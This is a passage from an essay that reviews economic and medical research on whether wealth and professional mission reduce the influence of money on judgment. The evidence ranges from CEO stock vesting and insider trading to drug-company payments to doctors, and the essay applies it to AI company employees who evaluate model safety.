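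Another part of the experiment bears more directly on saturation. The researchers offered some households €20 to post an envelope for a supposed study of the mail service. Sixty-nine percent of the rich households posted it, fewer than had returned Joost's transfer card for nothing. Among poor households, 60 percent posted the envelope for €20, while 48 percent returned the card. The €20 seems to have motivated the rich less than doing a stranger a small favor. Only 45 households of each kind received the offer, but the contrast between rich and poor was statistically clear.

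### Generosity with €100

Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015), in *Giving behavior of millionaires*, gave people with at least €1 million in the bank €100 each to divide between themselves and a stranger. When the stranger had a low income and could not reject the offer, the millionaires gave away most of the money on average, more than participants in earlier experiments of this kind. They gave less when the stranger could reject the offer and leave both with nothing.

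This is good evidence that rich people don't try to keep every euro they can. But €100 is worth much less to a millionaire than to the students who usually play these games, so giving it away takes less generosity. In American donation data, whether the rich look more generous depends on the measure. Andreoni and colleagues cite figures showing that 91 percent of households earning more than $200,000 give to charity, compared with 30 percent of those earning less than $15,000. Among households that give, however, the poorer group gives 3.6 percent of its income and the richer group 1.8 percent, which at γ = 1 is about half the sacrifice.

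### When the stake grows with the fortune

The envelope experiment and the giving games support the weak form of the saturation argument, that the same sum sways a rich person less than a poor one. That would be reassuring if a company offered a wealthy AI researcher a $500 speaking fee while they were judging its model. It is much less reassuring about equity, because the richest employees usually have the most at stake.

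For the rich Dutch households, €20 was less than a thousandth of one percent of their wealth. The same share of the hypothetical researcher's $20 million would be $160, but the cautious decision would cost them $9 million. To offer rich and poor households the same share of their wealth, the experimenters would have had to put about €1,800 in the rich households' envelopes, and nobody knows how many of those would have been returned.

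The tasks were also much simpler than judging an ambiguous safety test, because anyone holding Joost's envelope knew who owned the money and what they ought to do with it.

Taxes are one of the few cases in which richer people have more to gain by cheating, and there they seem to behave worse. Andreoni and colleagues cite several studies finding that richer people evade or avoid more tax. They also describe a survey of the Dutch population in which wealthier people were no more likely to lie, steal or accept bribes, but were more likely to cheat on their taxes. The survey relied on people's own reports, and rich people often face higher tax rates and have more income that is easy to hide. They may therefore be no less scrupulous than anyone else, but their wealth doesn't seem to have made them indifferent to the larger sums they can gain by cheating.

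## Wealthy executives and their own stock

Chief executives of listed companies are much more like senior AI staff than the Dutch households were. Many are rich, own a lot of stock in the company they run, and make decisions that can move its price. They also have much more than €20 at stake. Research on them mainly concerns investment, accounting and share sales, and few of the researchers had data on what the executives owned outside their companies.

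### How much executives own

A preliminary draft of *Why do some CEOs hold so much equity?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2014) covers 3,321 American chief executives between 1994 and 2010, excluding those who owned more than 10 percent of their company. They held about $45 million of equity on average, with a median of $18 million. More than two-thirds of the equity had vested, and the executives could apparently have sold most of the vested portion.

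Wealthy executives' choice to keep their stock bears on γ, which the earlier estimates measured only in people with ordinary incomes. An executive with a high γ would want extra pay for the risk of having so much wealth in one stock. Researchers who study executive pay usually assume that γ is 2 or 3. Armstrong and colleagues found that executives' pay did not fully compensate them for holding a typical amount of equity if γ was 2, but roughly did if γ was 1. Chief executives may therefore have a lower γ than researchers assume, which would weaken the saturation argument. They may also keep stock for other reasons, such as power over the company or overconfidence about its prospects. Between 25 and 40 percent of chief executives behaved as if they thought the market undervalued their company.

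American companies disclose how much of their stock an executive owns, but not the executive's houses, savings and other investments, so researchers in the United States have to estimate that outside wealth. Sweden taxed wealth until 2007 and kept records of it. *CEO Personal Wealth, Equity Incentives and Firm Performance* (Elsilä, Kallunki and colleagues, 2009) used those records to study chief executives of listed companies. These executives typically owned a very small fraction of their company, but their shares were often a significant part of their wealth. Even an executive who owns a tiny percentage of a company can therefore lose a lot if its share price falls.

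### What happens when equity vests

Comparing executives who own a lot of stock with those who own little can't show how owning it affects them. An executive who expects the company to thrive may both keep more shares and invest more, so the expectation would explain both. Share sales have the same problem, since an executive who sees trouble coming may both sell stock and cut investment.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, avoided much of this problem by measuring how much of a chief executive's equity was due to vest in each quarter. Boards mostly set the vesting dates when they grant the equity, and most grants take three to five years to vest fully, so the amount that vests in a given quarter depends little on what the company has learned that quarter. But it gives the executive a reason to care about that quarter's share price, because executives tend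 to sell some stock when it vests, to spread their risk or to pay the tax on it.

The study covered 26,724 quarters at American companies from 2006 to 2010. An average of $785,000 of the chief executive's equity vested per quarter, although none vested in 62 percent of quarters. Edmans and colleagues compared each company with itself at other times and adjusted for its cash, debt, recent share price and investment opportunities. When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, the executive sold about $140,000 more stock that quarter and the company cut back on research, buildings and equipment. The annual reduction was about 11 percent of the average rate of investment, or $1.8 million for a company of median size.

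Research spending lowers profits immediately but usually takes years to pay off, so cutting it makes a company look more profitable for a while. The companies were also more likely to issue positive forecasts of their own earnings in quarters when more equity vested, but no more likely to issue negative ones. Positive forecasts raised the share price by an average of 2.5 percent relative to the market. In quarters with such a forecast, chief executives made 56 percent of their share sales within about 15 trading days of it, compared with the 33 percent expected if sales were spread evenly. Many companies let executives trade only after earnings announcements, which is also when companies usually publish forecasts, so the timing alone doesn't prove that anyone planned it.

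Two innocent explanations for the investment cuts fit the evidence poorly. One is that boards schedule equity to vest when they expect investment opportunities to decline. But the result held for grants at least two years old, and few boards could predict a company's opportunities that precisely so far ahead. The other is that the executives were cutting waste, but then other costs should have fallen too. They didn't, and some of the lost investment seemed to return over the next three quarters. Edmans and colleagues acknowledge that these tests aren't conclusive, because they could see how much a company invested but not whether the investments were worth making.

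The executives' apparent gain was small. They sold an average of $958,000 of stock in the 20 trading days after a positive forecast, so a 2.5 percent higher price earned them about $24,000. At γ = 1, an executive with $18 million would get only about one seventieth as much utility from $24,000 as the invented analyst would get from the $200,000 bonus. If utility alone determined how strongly people respond to money, the $24,000 would probably have little influence on the executive.

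The executives probably gained more than that figure, which leaves out other ways of raising the price. They may also have wanted to protect their bonuses or jobs. But Edmans and colleagues cite other cases in which small sums seemed to influence wealthy people. For example, fees averaging $1,000 a meeting affected whether company directors attended. Like the laboratory experiments, this suggests that rich people may respond to sums that should be trivial to them.

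### Consequences for shareholders

*The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2019) studied share buybacks and acquisitions because later share prices give some indication of whether these were good decisions. When the equity vesting in a quarter was one standard deviation higher, a company was 1.2 percentage points more likely to buy back shares that quarter (the average was 37.5 percent) and 0.6 points more likely to announce an acquisition (the average was 15.8 percent).

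The table shows how shareholders' annual returns differed when more equity was vesting, in percentage points per standard deviation.

| Decision | Two quarters around it | First year after | Second year | Third year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyback | +0.61 | −1.11 | −0.75 | – | – |
| Acquisition | +1.47 | −0.79 | −0.37 (not significant) | −0.73 | −0.62 |

These decisions looked better at first and worse later, which is hard to explain if vesting simply makes executives more efficient. Chief executives also tended to sell their own shares shortly after using company money to buy back stock. If they had thought the stock was cheap, they would have had little reason to sell.

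A change in accounting rules provided another test. *Do top executives behave myopically?* (Sautner, 2016) describes research by Sautner and Tomislav Ladika on a rule adopted in December 2004 that made American companies count stock options as an expense. More than 700 companies avoided the charge on options they had already granted by letting them vest early. Their executives could then exercise those options immediately and would keep them if they left.

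These companies then cut investment. A one standard deviation increase in the share of options that vested early reduced investment by about $14 million at the median company. Chief executives exercised three times as many options as before and sold most of the resulting shares. The share of them who left voluntarily each year rose from 6.9 to 11 percent. The companies chose whether to speed up vesting, so they may have differed from those that didn't. But they had an accounting reason for doing so that was unrelated to their investment plans.

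Some of this behavior looks like deliberate self-interest, especially selling shares straight after a buyback. Cutting research is more ambiguous, because an executive who is about to sell may sincerely come to see a long project as a poor investment. The studies can't distinguish deliberate self-interest from a sincere change of mind, but they do suggest that wealthy people make different decisions for their companies when they will soon be able to sell their own equity. The end of Anthropic's lockup may have a similar effect, since many employees will become free to sell within a short period.

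Executives who can't sell their shares for years have a reason to protect the company's long-term value, and Edmans and colleagues argue that such equity may discourage shortsighted decisions. Longer vesting could therefore make an AI company's employees more careful about a release that would embarrass the company two years later. It would do much less to help them accept that the company should stop building its main product, because stopping would lower the value of their shares however long they had to hold them.

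### Equity and false accounts

Evidence is mixed on whether companies publish more false accounts when their executives own more stock, as we would expect if owning stock commonly led executives to deceive investors. Several studies cited by Edmans and colleagues found that executives with more equity managed reported earnings more aggressively, but another found no connection between equity and accounting fraud. Other researchers compared chief executives who had different equity incentives but similar companies and circumstances. They found no evidence that stronger incentives went with more accounting irregularities, and some evidence that they went with fewer.

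Owning stock may discourage executives from falsifying accounts as well as tempt them to do it. False accounts can raise the share price, but the price may collapse if someone discovers the truth. An executive with most of their fortune in the company would gain from the higher price and lose heavily in the collapse. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether the executive owns shares or options.

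An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The holder gains a lot if the share price rises far above that price, but loses no more than the option's value if it falls far below. Options can therefore make executives more willing to take risks. *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (2013) separately measured how much executives gained from a higher share price and how much they gained from a more volatile one. Misreporting was more common when executives gained more from volatility. Once the analysis accounted for this, how much they gained from a higher price no longer explained misreporting.

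This result is somewhat reassuring about AI staff, even though many of them hold options. When a share price is far above the price at which employees can buy, their options gain and lose value much like ordinary shares. Anthropic's employees could buy at an average of $2.91, while the stock has traded above $80. They would lose almost as much from a collapse as if they owned the shares, so their options give them little reason to welcome volatility.

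Studies may also have disagreed because misreporting has several causes. *Measuring Misreporting Incentives and Severity* used American enforcement records to separate three kinds: misreporting by executives for personal wealth, by companies responding to market pressure, and by subordinates whom managers had failed to supervise. Separating them helped explain the earlier disagreement, because a study that combines all three could miss the effect of executives' equity on the first kind.

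None of this research rules out unconscious bias. Executives who knowingly falsify figures risk getting caught, because regulators can challenge those figures. An AI evaluator who interprets an ambiguous test result generously faces much less risk.

### Whether outside wealth reduces the response

Most of these studies can't show whether executives with more outside wealth respond less to their stock. The Swedish records allow a closer test. *Do an Insider's Wealth and Income Matter in the Decision to Engage* (Kallunki, 2018) describes research that divided insiders at listed companies into three groups by wealth and income. On average, the middle group had 26 times as much wealth as the poorest, and the richest had 46 times as much as the poorest.

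Insiders in the poorest group tended to sell just before the price fell. In the month after a sale, the stock did 1.7 percent worse than the market on average, and they sold more before larger falls. Richer insiders showed no clear sign of this. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other reasons to sell, such as taxes, a need for cash, or a wish to diversify. Insiders with criminal convictions were more likely to sell ahead of a fall, but only among the poorer insiders.

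This supports the weak form of the saturation argument. The money seems to have tempted rich insiders less, at least when taking it could harm them. But insiders at every level of wealth tended to buy just before the price rose. Kallunki attributes the difference to reputation, because the press, investors and regulators are more suspicious of insiders who sell before bad news than of those who buy before good news. Wealth may have made insiders unwilling to risk their reputations for a modest profit they still wanted. An AI employee who interprets a test result generously takes little reputational risk at the time, so the same concern may not restrain them.

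Trading ahead of the market also requires an accurate view of the company. The Swedish results therefore concern how people use accurate information, not the distorted beliefs that equity-driven bias would produce.

In an earlier Swedish study, *Why do insiders trade?*, Kallunki, Nilsson and Hellström (2009) found that insiders with a large share of their wealth in the company's stock sold more before bad earnings news than those with a small share. This suggests that two equally rich insiders, like the two hypothetical researchers with $20 million, could behave differently if one had more of their wealth in the stock. But the study also found that taxes, behavioral biases and the wish to rebalance investments played the largest part in insiders' trading.

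American evidence on illegal trading suggests the opposite. *Do They Do It for the Money?* (Bhattacharya and Marshall, 2011) examined top executives indicted for insider trading between 1989 and 2002. Indictments were more common among richer executives, even after adjustments for age, company size and how much money each trade could make. Bhattacharya and Marshall had expected poorer executives to commit more insider trading, because they needed the money more and had less future pay to lose. In one well-known case, authorities accused Martha Stewart of avoiding a loss of $45,673, about 0.007 percent of her $650 million fortune.

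Bhattacharya and Marshall also tried to account for prosecutors pursuing rich people to set an example, and their results didn't change. They suggest that hubris or company culture might explain the crimes better than money does. The Swedish study mostly covers trades that carried little legal risk, while the American one covers a small number of people whom prosecutors thought they could convict. Wealth could therefore make executives more cautious on average without restraining the few who think they will get away with a crime.

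Another kind of evidence comes from changes in a person's wealth. *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* (Dimmock, Gerken and van Alfen, 2021) compared American financial advisers who worked at the same firm and lived in the same ZIP code. Advisers whose homes lost more value committed more misconduct afterward, including against customers in other states whom the local housing market had not affected. Some of this misconduct was clearly deliberate, such as making needless trades in a customer's account.

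This comes close to holding the temptation at work constant while changing outside wealth, and it suggests that losing wealth makes misconduct more likely. But a sudden loss may cause a desperation that someone with a small but stable fortune wouldn't feel. Probably few of these advisers were rich enough to test saturation. For AI staff, the result gives some support to Joe Carlsmith's worry about outside wealth that falls along with the AI industry.

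### Why boards give rich executives more stock

Becker (2006), in *Wealth and Executive Compensation*, found that Swedish chief executives with more outside wealth received stronger financial incentives. Giving them extra stock would seem pointless if wealth made people indifferent to money.

Becker's explanation is that rich people can bear a risk of a given size more easily. Suppose a board gives an executive stock that is equally likely to gain or lose $1 million. At γ = 2, an executive with $2 million would need about $500,000 in guaranteed pay to compensate for the risk, while one with $20 million would need only about $50,000. Stock is therefore a cheaper way to motivate the richer executive, so the board gives them more of it.

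He considered whether the pattern arose because rich executives had enough power to demand better terms. It was no stronger at companies where owners probably supervised executives less closely. It also held for one of his two measures of incentives when he used executives' wealth from earlier years, typically before the company hired them. Wealthier executives did not receive more pay overall, which makes greater skill a less likely explanation.

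The finding is also compatible with a limited form of saturation, in which boards give rich executives stronger incentives because it takes more money to influence them. Under both explanations, enough stock still affects executives' decisions, but it need not bias their judgment. Stock might make a rich executive work harder without changing how they read the evidence. Becker measured the incentives executives received but did not measure how they responded.

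His result does show why a rich person's tolerance for risk may not reduce a conflict of interest. If richer people are more comfortable with larger stakes, they may end up with more money that depends on their decisions. An AI employee with substantial savings can afford to keep more of their company stock, while a colleague who needs to buy a house may have to sell.

### Bankers who believed in the housing boom

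Researchers have looked at whether bankers protected their own money before the 2008 financial crisis, to find out whether they knew what was coming. Someone who knowingly sells a dangerous product would likely protect their own money, while someone who sincerely believes the product is safe has no reason to.

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked up the homes of 400 midlevel managers whose firms packaged mortgages into securities or invested in them. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts, most of whom worked for similar financial firms, and 400 lawyers. If the managers expected house prices to crash, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

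They did neither. In 2005, the managers made about 12 purchases of a second home or a more expensive one for every 100 homeowners among them, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The gap between managers and analysts was widest in Southern California, where the boom and crash were much larger than in New York. From 2000 to 2010, trading homes instead of keeping the ones they already had lowered the managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than it lowered the analysts', after adjusting for age.

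Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities traded especially badly. Their performance was 6 percentage points worse than that of managers who invested in the securities, even though one might expect the sellers to know the most about any defects. This resembles the experiments in which sellers' agents valued a company more highly than buyers' agents did. The gap could also reflect selection, if people who were already optimistic about housing chose jobs selling mortgages.

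The managers may also have bought homes because they could suddenly afford them. Among those who bought, average income rose from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it, a larger increase than the analysts had. But if the managers had expected a crash, they should also have expected their incomes to fall and spent cautiously relative to what they were earning. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of such caution, although their income data were imprecise. The managers were also more likely than the other groups to sell during the crash the homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

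The study can't show that managers thought every mortgage they sold was sound. The managers weren't subprime borrowers (people with poor credit), so they could have known that subprime loans were bad while believing that home prices in their own neighborhoods were safe. Some may have bet against housing in ways that property records don't reveal. Perhaps nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available, in which case the managers were wrong without being biased.

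Even if the managers were sincerely mistaken, their pay could still have contributed to the mistake. Cheng and colleagues point out that bad incentives can distort beliefs, so bonuses for selling mortgages may have helped persuade managers that mortgages were safe. If so, their home purchases would be evidence of how fully they had convinced themselves.

The banks' chief executives had much more to lose. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) found that at the end of 2006, the heads of 95 American banks and other lenders held equity in their companies worth $87.5 million on average, with a median of $35.6 million. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held more than $1 billion, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $912 million.

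More than three-quarters of the executives reported no share sales before the end of 2008, and a search of trading records found no transactions to insure their holdings against a fall. The executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million, and they also lost heavily on their options.

Banks whose chief executives had more money at stake did worse. When an executive's dollar gain from a 1 percent rise in the share price was one standard deviation higher, the bank's returns from July 2007 to December 2008 were 9.6 percentage points lower. The percentage of the bank that the executive owned had no clear relationship with its returns. Wishful thinking could explain the lower returns if executives with more to lose found it harder to believe that their banks' loans were going bad. Fahlenbrach and Stulz give a simpler explanation, which is that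 executives with more stock tried harder to do what shareholders wanted and took risks that seemed profitable at the time.

Other researchers put more blame on pay. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* sets out the view that executives' pay encouraged excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. Bankers had received large cash bonuses and sold shares during the good years, and they kept that money when the stock collapsed. Someone who has already taken out enough to be comfortable for life may be willing to gamble with the rest. A chief executive may also hold on to shares during a crisis because selling them could start a panic.

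Still, most bankers did not handle their own money as if they saw the crash coming. Many seem to have believed what they told others, and neither wealth nor inside knowledge prevented the mistake. Anthropic employees who declined to sell in the tender offer, or who used money from earlier sales to buy more stock, probably believe in their company too. Their choices are good evidence of that belief but poor evidence that they judge the company's risks accurately, because bankers made similar choices before prices fell.

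The bankers' losses also count against the idea that equity makes people careful because a disaster would cost them their fortune. Fuld stood to lose more than $900 million if Lehman failed, and it still failed. Even a banker who judged the risks perfectly would have had reason to protect only the shareholders' money, since deposit insurance and government rescues shifted some of the losses to the public. Similarly, an AI company's share price may reflect the cost of a scandal or a lawsuit, but it would fall no further for a catastrophe that killed millions of people than for one that only bankrupted the company.

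## Physicians, who are well paid and sworn to serve patients

Evidence about physicians bears on both arguments, because many physicians are rich and their profession explicitly tells them to put patients first. Researchers can also see much of what physicians do, because Medicare, the American public insurance program that covers nearly everyone over 65, keeps records of treatments and prescriptions. Since 2013, drug and device companies have also had to report most of their payments to doctors.

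*Who Values Human Capitalists' Human Capital?* (Gottlieb, Polyakova and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to measure the incomes of 965,000 American physicians. In 2017, physicians earned an average of $350,000 and a median of $265,000. About 24 percent were in the top 1 percent of the national income distribution, including 16 percent of primary care doctors and 57 percent of surgeons.

Doctors care about pay despite their vocation. Gottlieb and colleagues estimate that if primary care paid 5 percent more, graduates of the five top-ranked medical schools would be 4.8 percent more likely to enter it. Joe Carlsmith has a similar concern that lower pay would drive some strong researchers away from AI safety roles.

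These figures measure income, and a typical doctor has far less wealth than the $44 million of stock that Anthropic employees held on average at the listing. But if money still sways doctors' judgment, a high income and a serious ethic of service don't make people immune, which counts against the strong form of both arguments. The weak forms are harder to test because little research compares doctors by wealth or devotion.

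### How doctors respond to higher fees

Medicare assigns each medical service a number of units meant to reflect the resources the service requires. The doctor's fee is roughly that number multiplied by a national dollar rate and an adjustment for local costs. Medicare regularly revises the units for some services. Because doctors perform different mixes of services, each revision raises some doctors' pay more than others'.

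Gottlieb and colleagues used these revisions to see how the same doctors behaved as their fees changed. When Medicare's rates rose by 10 percent, doctors aged 40 to 55 billed for 4.4 percent more care. Doctors aged 56 to 70, who have had longer to save, responded about as strongly, and they also put off retirement when their earnings rose.

These responses are hard to reconcile with a very high γ. A 10 percent rise in Medicare rates increased the younger group's earnings by only 2.4 percent, partly because doctors have other sources of income. Medicare work then paid 10 percent more, but the higher earnings made each dollar worth 2.4γ percent less to these doctors. By the reasoning Raj Chetty applied to ordinary workers, they should have worked more only if γ was below about 4. This limit is loose, because some doctors may have switched from other patients to Medicare patients, which would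 make sense at any γ.

An earlier change in the fee system provides a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes some people's incentives for reasons unrelated to their behavior. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians’ Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, studied Medicare's 1997 merger of its 210 payment areas into 89. Doctors in the cheaper, mostly rural parts of a merged area generally got a raise, while those in the more expensive, mostly urban parts got a cut. Because the merger was administrative, there is little reason to think that patients' needs changed at the same time in the same places.

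Clemens and Gottlieb compared the care that doctors provided before and after the merger, adjusting for differences between urban and rural trends. A 2 percent increase in payment led to about 3 percent more care over several years. Doctors gave each patient more intensive services rather than treating more patients.

The response was strongest for relatively elective procedures, such as cataract removal and joint replacement. These made up a third of all care but about two-thirds of the increase, and a 2 percent raise led doctors to perform roughly 8 percent more of them. Raises hardly changed the number of services that leave doctors less discretion, such as dialysis, cancer procedures and the repair of broken hips.

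### Biased judgment or ordinary work

Much of this could be an ordinary labor supply response. A higher fee makes it worthwhile to hire another nurse, learn a new procedure or retire a year later, and none of these requires a doctor to misjudge what patients need. Some of the added care may also have been good for patients but too unprofitable to offer at the old fee.

Doctors may also knowingly trade a little of the patient's interest for their own. Clemens and Gottlieb model doctors who care about both their income and their patients' health, and who understand what each treatment does. Such doctors should respond most when many patients would benefit moderately from more care, and least when extra care would be useless or harmful. Doctors did respond this way, but motivated reasoning would produce much the same pattern. Whether a cataract is bad enough to remove is a matter of judgment,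 so a doctor with a reason to operate can easily find a case for it, while few could persuade themselves that an unbroken hip needs repair.

Among people with heart disease, higher payments to doctors led to more care but had no clear effect on deaths, hospital stays or heart attacks. The estimates were imprecise, so the extra care could have done some good. If it did none, some doctors either knew that and provided it anyway or wrongly believed that it helped. These two possibilities can't be told apart from the billing records, which don't include what doctors believed.

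Clemens and Gottlieb also followed 475,834 patients with lower back pain. Higher fees seemed to lead to more office visits and physical therapy, which rarely do harm, but had no clear effect on spinal injections or on spinal surgery, which carries serious risks and offers limited benefits. Clemens and Gottlieb suggest that moderate financial incentives don't generally lead doctors to expose patients to real danger for little expected benefit.

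This is some of the best evidence in medicine for the mission argument, because it suggests that doctors' commitment to patients holds when the danger is plain. But the estimates were too imprecise to establish that surgery and injections responded less than office visits did. An AI evaluator deciding whether 3 failures in 200 trials matter is also more like the doctor judging a cataract.

### A robot maker's payments to surgeons

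Payments from companies are a more direct conflict of interest, because a company wants doctors to choose its product. *Receipt of Industry Payments and Surgeons' Adoption of Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Loh, Norton and colleagues, 2026) examined payments from Intuitive Surgical, which dominated the market for surgical robots. The study covered 20,313 surgeons who performed four common types of operation on 886,385 Medicare patients between 2011 and 2021. About 29 percent of the surgeons received a payment, for purposes such as education, travel or consulting.

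The other 14,380 surgeons never received a payment and were the comparison group. They were older on average, so Loh and colleagues gave more weight to those who resembled the surgeons who received payments in age, experience, patients and hospitals. Surgeons who received payments increased their use of the robot from 0.8 percent of operations to 11.6 percent, while use in the comparison group rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. The difference between the two increases was 9.9 percentage points.

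Surgeons who received larger payments had larger increases. Those who received $500 or less rose from 1.5 to 3.7 percent, and those who received more than $10,000 rose from 0.4 to 17 percent. The second group received at least 20 times as much money per surgeon, and its increase in percentage points was about 7.5 times as large. If the payments caused these increases, larger payments had a larger effect, but not a proportionally larger one.

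But surgeons have to learn to use the robot, and the manufacturer often funds the training. When a hospital buys its first robot, its surgeons may attend the company's course, which the company reports as a payment, and then start operating with the robot. The payment would come just before the switch to robotic surgery even if it didn't influence anyone's judgment. Loh and colleagues could not see which hospitals owned a robot. Neither group had used robots much before, so their similar earlier trends are only weak evidence that they would have stayed similar without the payments.

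Loh and colleagues argue that training costs alone can't explain why robot use kept rising with the size of the payment. However, they grouped surgeons by total payments, and some surgeons may have earned large fees for teaching others because they were already enthusiastic users. The study is good evidence that surgeons who receive more money use the robot more, but much weaker evidence of how much payments distort a surgeon's choice.

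### Cancer drugs that patients don't need

Prescribing more of a company's drug doesn't necessarily harm patients. *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* (Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues, 2023) therefore covers four treatments that oncologists had reason to avoid. Expert guidance discouraged two of them: denosumab, a bone-strengthening drug, for patients with one type of prostate cancer, and growth factors for white blood cells for patients whose chemotherapy carried a low risk of infection. The other two were nab-paclitaxel, an expensive form of a standard drug that works no better than the usual form, and branded drugs with cheaper equivalents.

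The study compared Medicare patients whose oncologist had received a payment related to the drug in the previous year with patients whose oncologist had not. The median amount ranged from $60 to $156, depending on the drug.

| Treatment | Patients treated, no payment | Patients treated, payment | Difference for the same oncologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denosumab | 31.4% | 49.5% | +7.4 points |
| White-cell growth factors | 26.6% | 32.1% | +0.4 (not significant) |
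| Nab-paclitaxel | 7.3% | 15.1% | +1.7 points |
| Branded drugs | 88.3% | 83.5% | +1.2 (not significant) |

The last column compares patients each oncologist treated soon after receiving a payment with patients the same oncologist treated at other times. This removes the effect of lasting differences between doctors, such as their training or a general fondness for expensive drugs. The gap for each of the first three treatments shrinks by more than half, so much of the original gap seems to reflect which doctors receive payments. But the comparison could also understate the influence of money, because a doctor already won over by years of company lunches might prescribe the drug just as often in a year without one.

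The growth factor result is informative because it came from 271,485 patients and had a narrow margin of error. The result for branded drugs was too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that clear advice may explain the difference between growth factors and denosumab. A prominent list from the oncologists' professional society advised against the growth factors, while the main guideline on denosumab was more nuanced. This suggests that an AI company should decide before a test which results would stop a release.

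Denosumab can destroy bone in the jaw and cause a fatal drop in calcium, so some of this unnecessary treatment put patients in danger, which the oncologists presumably didn't intend. Mitchell and colleagues cite surveys in which doctors consistently said their dealings with drug companies, including gifts, benefited patients. A doctor who believes this sees no conflict between accepting lunch and serving patients, just as an AI employee may see none between the company's mission and its share price. Doctors may also feel they deserve the gifts, as trainees seemed to in the experiment that reminded them of their sacrifices.

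### Whether richer doctors respond less

One way to test whether payments influence doctors less when they earn more is to compare specialties, since surgeons earn far more than primary care doctors. *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) matched company payments to the prescriptions of 725,169 doctors. In each of 12 specialties, the prescriptions of doctors who received the most from companies cost more per patient than those of colleagues who received nothing. The difference ranged from $27 among general surgeons to $2,931 among neurologists. General surgeons who received payments prescribed a smaller proportion of branded drugs than those who did not.

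The difference among surgeons may be small because they mainly operate, rather than because of saturation. Neurologists can prescribe extremely expensive drugs, so the same change in habits would cost much more in neurology. In the study by Loh and colleagues, where the payments concerned a tool that general surgeons use in their operations, the association was large.

Results from cardiology are no clearer. Patients take antiplatelet drugs after a doctor has placed a stent to hold an artery open. *Associations Between Industry Payments to Physicians for Antiplatelet Drugs* (Yanagisawa, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2021) covered 7,456 cardiologists. Each additional $100 in payments for these drugs was associated with 0.5 more stents per 1,000 diagnostic procedures, compared with an average of about 300. Among interventional cardiologists, who specialize in such procedures, the estimate was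 0.2 and not statistically significant. That could reflect a weaker response or a smaller sample, and the study had no data on either group's income.

The closest thing to a direct test concerns doctors' efforts to earn more rather than payments from companies. In *Reference Incomes, Loss Aversion, and Physician Behavior*, Rizzo and Zeckhauser analyzed surveys of 641 young, self-employed male doctors in the United States. The doctors reported their 1986 income and, a year later, what income they would consider adequate at their stage of career. They reported their income again four years after the first figure.

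In 1986, 408 of the doctors earned less than they considered adequate. Their incomes grew by 142 percent on average over the four years, compared with 64 percent for the 233 doctors who already earned enough by their own standard. Doctors with unusually low incomes tend to catch up anyway, and Rizzo and Zeckhauser estimated that this explained about 42 percent of the gap. Among the doctors who earned too little by their own standard, those whose standard was 10 percent higher went on to earn about 6 percent more, after adjustments for earlier income, specialty and other differences. Among the rest, the income they considered adequate had no significant relationship with later income.

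The doctors who fell short mostly earned more per hour rather than working more hours. They could have done this by charging more, shortening appointments or choosing more profitable treatments, but the surveys don't show which. Some of these changes could have left patients worse off.

This supports a version of saturation in which people push less hard for money once they have what they consider enough. But each doctor set their own standard of enough, so the finding does not compare rich doctors with poor ones. Among doctors who already had enough, the standard also rose, from about $130,000 in 1987 to $205,000 in 1991, an increase of 58 percent. AI employees' idea of enough may likewise rise as they get richer.

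### What a $20 meal can do

Most drug company payments to doctors are small. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, by DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, examined 279,669 doctors and the payments companies made in 2013 in connection with four heavily prescribed brand-name drugs. Ninety-five percent of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

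Doctors who received a single meal promoting one of these drugs were more likely to prescribe it instead of others in its class. The odds were 18 percent higher for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, 52 percent higher for the blood pressure drug olmesartan, 70 percent higher for nebivolol, another blood pressure drug, and 118 percent higher for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Doctors who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the promoted drugs at higher rates. The differences were small in absolute terms. Desvenlafaxine made up only 0.6 percent of prescriptions in its class, so doubling the odds would still leave it a little above 1 percent.

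A $20 meal adds almost nothing to a doctor's wealth. At γ = 1, a doctor with $2 million would get about 1/9,500 as much utility from $20 as the hypothetical analyst would get from the $200,000 bonus. So if meals change what doctors prescribe, it is not because of what the money can buy.

The drug industry's trade group told Fortune (2016) that the study "cherry-picks" prescribing data. A more serious objection is that companies may send their representatives to doctors who already favor the drug. The study can't rule this out. It measured prescriptions for all of 2013 but meals only from August, so many of the prescriptions came before the meal. According to TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals, Physicians Are More Likely to Prescribe*, DeJong and colleagues adjusted for differences such as specialty, experience and how often doctors prescribed branded drugs in general. Those adjustments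 don't account for an earlier preference for one particular drug, and DeJong and colleagues describe the result only as an association.

Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, addressed this objection by following the same doctors over time, more than 20,000 of them, who prescribed cancer drugs between 2014 and 2018. Meals made up 97 percent of the payments, and 90 percent of payments were below $35. For each doctor and drug, they compared spending on the drug before and after the doctor's first payment for it in at least a year. They used doctors who received no payment for the drug to account for changes in prescribing that would have happened anyway.

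Before the payment, the two groups followed similar trends. Spending on the drug rose in the month of the payment, averaged 4 percent more over the next year, and then returned to normal. Targeting could explain this only if representatives tended to visit just as doctors were about to prescribe more. The effect is far smaller than the differences in the study of single meals, though the drugs and measures differed. The result applies mainly to occasional contact, because the study excluded doctors whom companies paid constantly.

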